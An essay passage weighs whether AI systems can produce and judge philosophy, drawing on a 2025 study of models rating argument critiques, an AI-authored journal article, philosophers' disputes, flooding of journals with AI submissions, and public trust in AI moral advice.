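Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models give better answers than most undergraduates but worse ones than PhD students. This is one reader's impression, and few controlled studies exist to compare it with.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested models as judges. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics, and rated each critique by hand from 0 to 1. The models then rated the same critiques. Whenever a model put two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, its penalty was the gap between the human ratings, so reversing a 0.9 and a 0.2 cost 0.7. The average penalties included these:

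| Judge | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o, a 2024 model | 0.146 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

GPT-5's penalty was less than half that of random guessing. But one person, Emery Cooper, gave all the human ratings in this comparison, so the scores partly measure agreement with her. The models may also have relied on style, because the AI-written critiques in the collection were disproportionately weak.

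One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that she is right about what people ought to do. The human raters gave this critique 0 or 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

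Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference, and sometimes made their ratings worse. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefits don't carry over to philosophy. If they are right, Shulman's plan is less likely to work, because it depends on methods carrying over from checkable questions to philosophical ones. But models that were better in general also tended to be better judges of philosophy. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

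With human help, AI can already write philosophy that a leading journal will publish. In July 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article written mostly by Anthropic's Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" working with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected some errors. This wasn't a blind test, because the journal knew how he had written the article, as Svensson (2026) points out in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*.

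The *AI Philosophy Competition*, now under way, is a fairer test. Entrants had to submit essays written mainly by AI, each with a report on how they produced it. The judges, who include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

### What philosophers think of it

In a post on Leiter Reports, Daniel Kaufman attacked colleagues who use AI in their research. He thinks they treat philosophy as a way of accumulating truths, although its main questions have stayed open for millennia. In his view, philosophy is closer to literature, so it matters who wrote it, and software that can't feel or care can contribute little on beauty or obligation.

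David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, replied that the argument depends on whether the value of philosophy lies in the finished work or in the process of producing it. If it lies in the process, AI can't do philosophy for us. If it lies in the work, AI can do philosophy once it writes something as good as Daniel Dennett's book on free will, *Elbow Room*. Wallace doesn't expect that any time soon, but he isn't confident.

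Other commenters took a middle position. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested that philosophers do accumulate results, such as knowing which arguments against a theory fail and why. Much of that work is trying one objection after another, and he expects AI to become very good at it. Officials would find a record of these results useful even if it didn't show which theory is true.

Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports on a three-year study by Yibo Meng and three colleagues of 16 philosophy scholars. The scholars judged anonymised answers to philosophical questions and gave repeated interviews. As they came to recognise AI's formal competence, they also defined more sharply what they counted as "genuinely philosophical thinking". They may have discovered a real limit of AI, or raised the standard because AI had met the old one. Sixteen people are too few to show what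 the profession thinks.

### More arguments, the same number of readers

Even excellent AI philosophy would have to find readers. *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl, 2026) bases the estimate in its title on AI-detection software run on a sample of 11,954 papers from 2021 to 2026. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals.

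Suppose referees can read 1,000 papers a year and used to receive 1,000, of which 100 were good. With AI, authors submit 5,000, of which 200 are good. If the referees choose 1,000 of them at random, they will find only about 40 good papers, so fewer than half as many good papers will reach readers as before, even though authors are writing twice as many. AI referees could clear the backlog, but only if they can judge philosophy well.

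The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) that expert authorship is some evidence that a text's view deserves attention, and that AI authorship is weaker evidence. Another philosopher, quoted in Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), disagrees, arguing that a good paper, like a proof, is valuable because of what readers understand after reading it, whoever wrote it. Both can be right, since knowing who wrote a paper helps people decide whether to read it but is much less useful once they have read it.

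*Philosophy & Public Affairs* banned AI-authored work in August 2026, soon after publishing Goldstein's article. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the journal's explanation that journals identify talented researchers as well as spreading knowledge, and that few other institutions can identify them. The ban removes one of the usual ways for AI-authored work to gain expert acceptance, though it doesn't mean the editors thought AI philosophy was bad.

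### Would the public and legislators listen?

The public may be less wary than the profession. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of AI's uses across academic subjects, cites evidence that laypeople found GPT-4's ethical advice highly trustworthy. In experiments reported in *A moral Turing test* (2026), people read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or an AI had written them. They were right less than 75 percent of the time, and overall they didn't agree more with either source.

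Agreeing with a paragraph in an experiment is very different from accepting a law because an AI system recommended it. Mary Warnock doubted whether people would defer to experts in ethics, and her doubts may apply to AI systems too. AI advice also wouldn't give a legislature a reason to act sooner. Congress passed a law on research ethics after news reports exposed the Tuskegee study, and better arguments about consent would not have exposed it.

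AI could speed up acceptance by persuading people one at a time. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Philipp Schoenegger and others in which language models were more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade. But a model that can persuade people of a correct view can probably also persuade them of a false one, in which case faster acceptance would spread the mistake.

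A few widely used models could also make opinion too uniform. If eleven advisers each have a 60 percent chance of being right and think independently, a majority of them will be right about 75 percent of the time. If they all take their answer from the same model, and it is right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time. Their agreement would look like strong evidence but would be one opinion repeated eleven times. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people trust AI systems where different methods converge, but this has the same problem, because systems trained on much the same writing may share the same mistakes.

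AI may be most useful for finding mid-level principles. Clay and Ontiveros suggested tools that simulate a believer in a given position, so that a philosopher could ask what a Platonist would say. A committee could use them to test a draft rule on simulated Kantians, utilitarians and Catholics, then revise it until all of them found it acceptable. The committee would then have to ask real Kantians, utilitarians and Catholics whether they accept the rule, a check that most philosophical questions don't allow, because they might still disagree about a draft that satisfied every simulated critic. PulseAugur's *AI models show artificial consensus, collapsing philosophical heterogeneity* summarises a study in which language models standing in for people on philosophical questions gave answers that were too uniform, partly because the models answered as if specialists in a field agree with each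 other.
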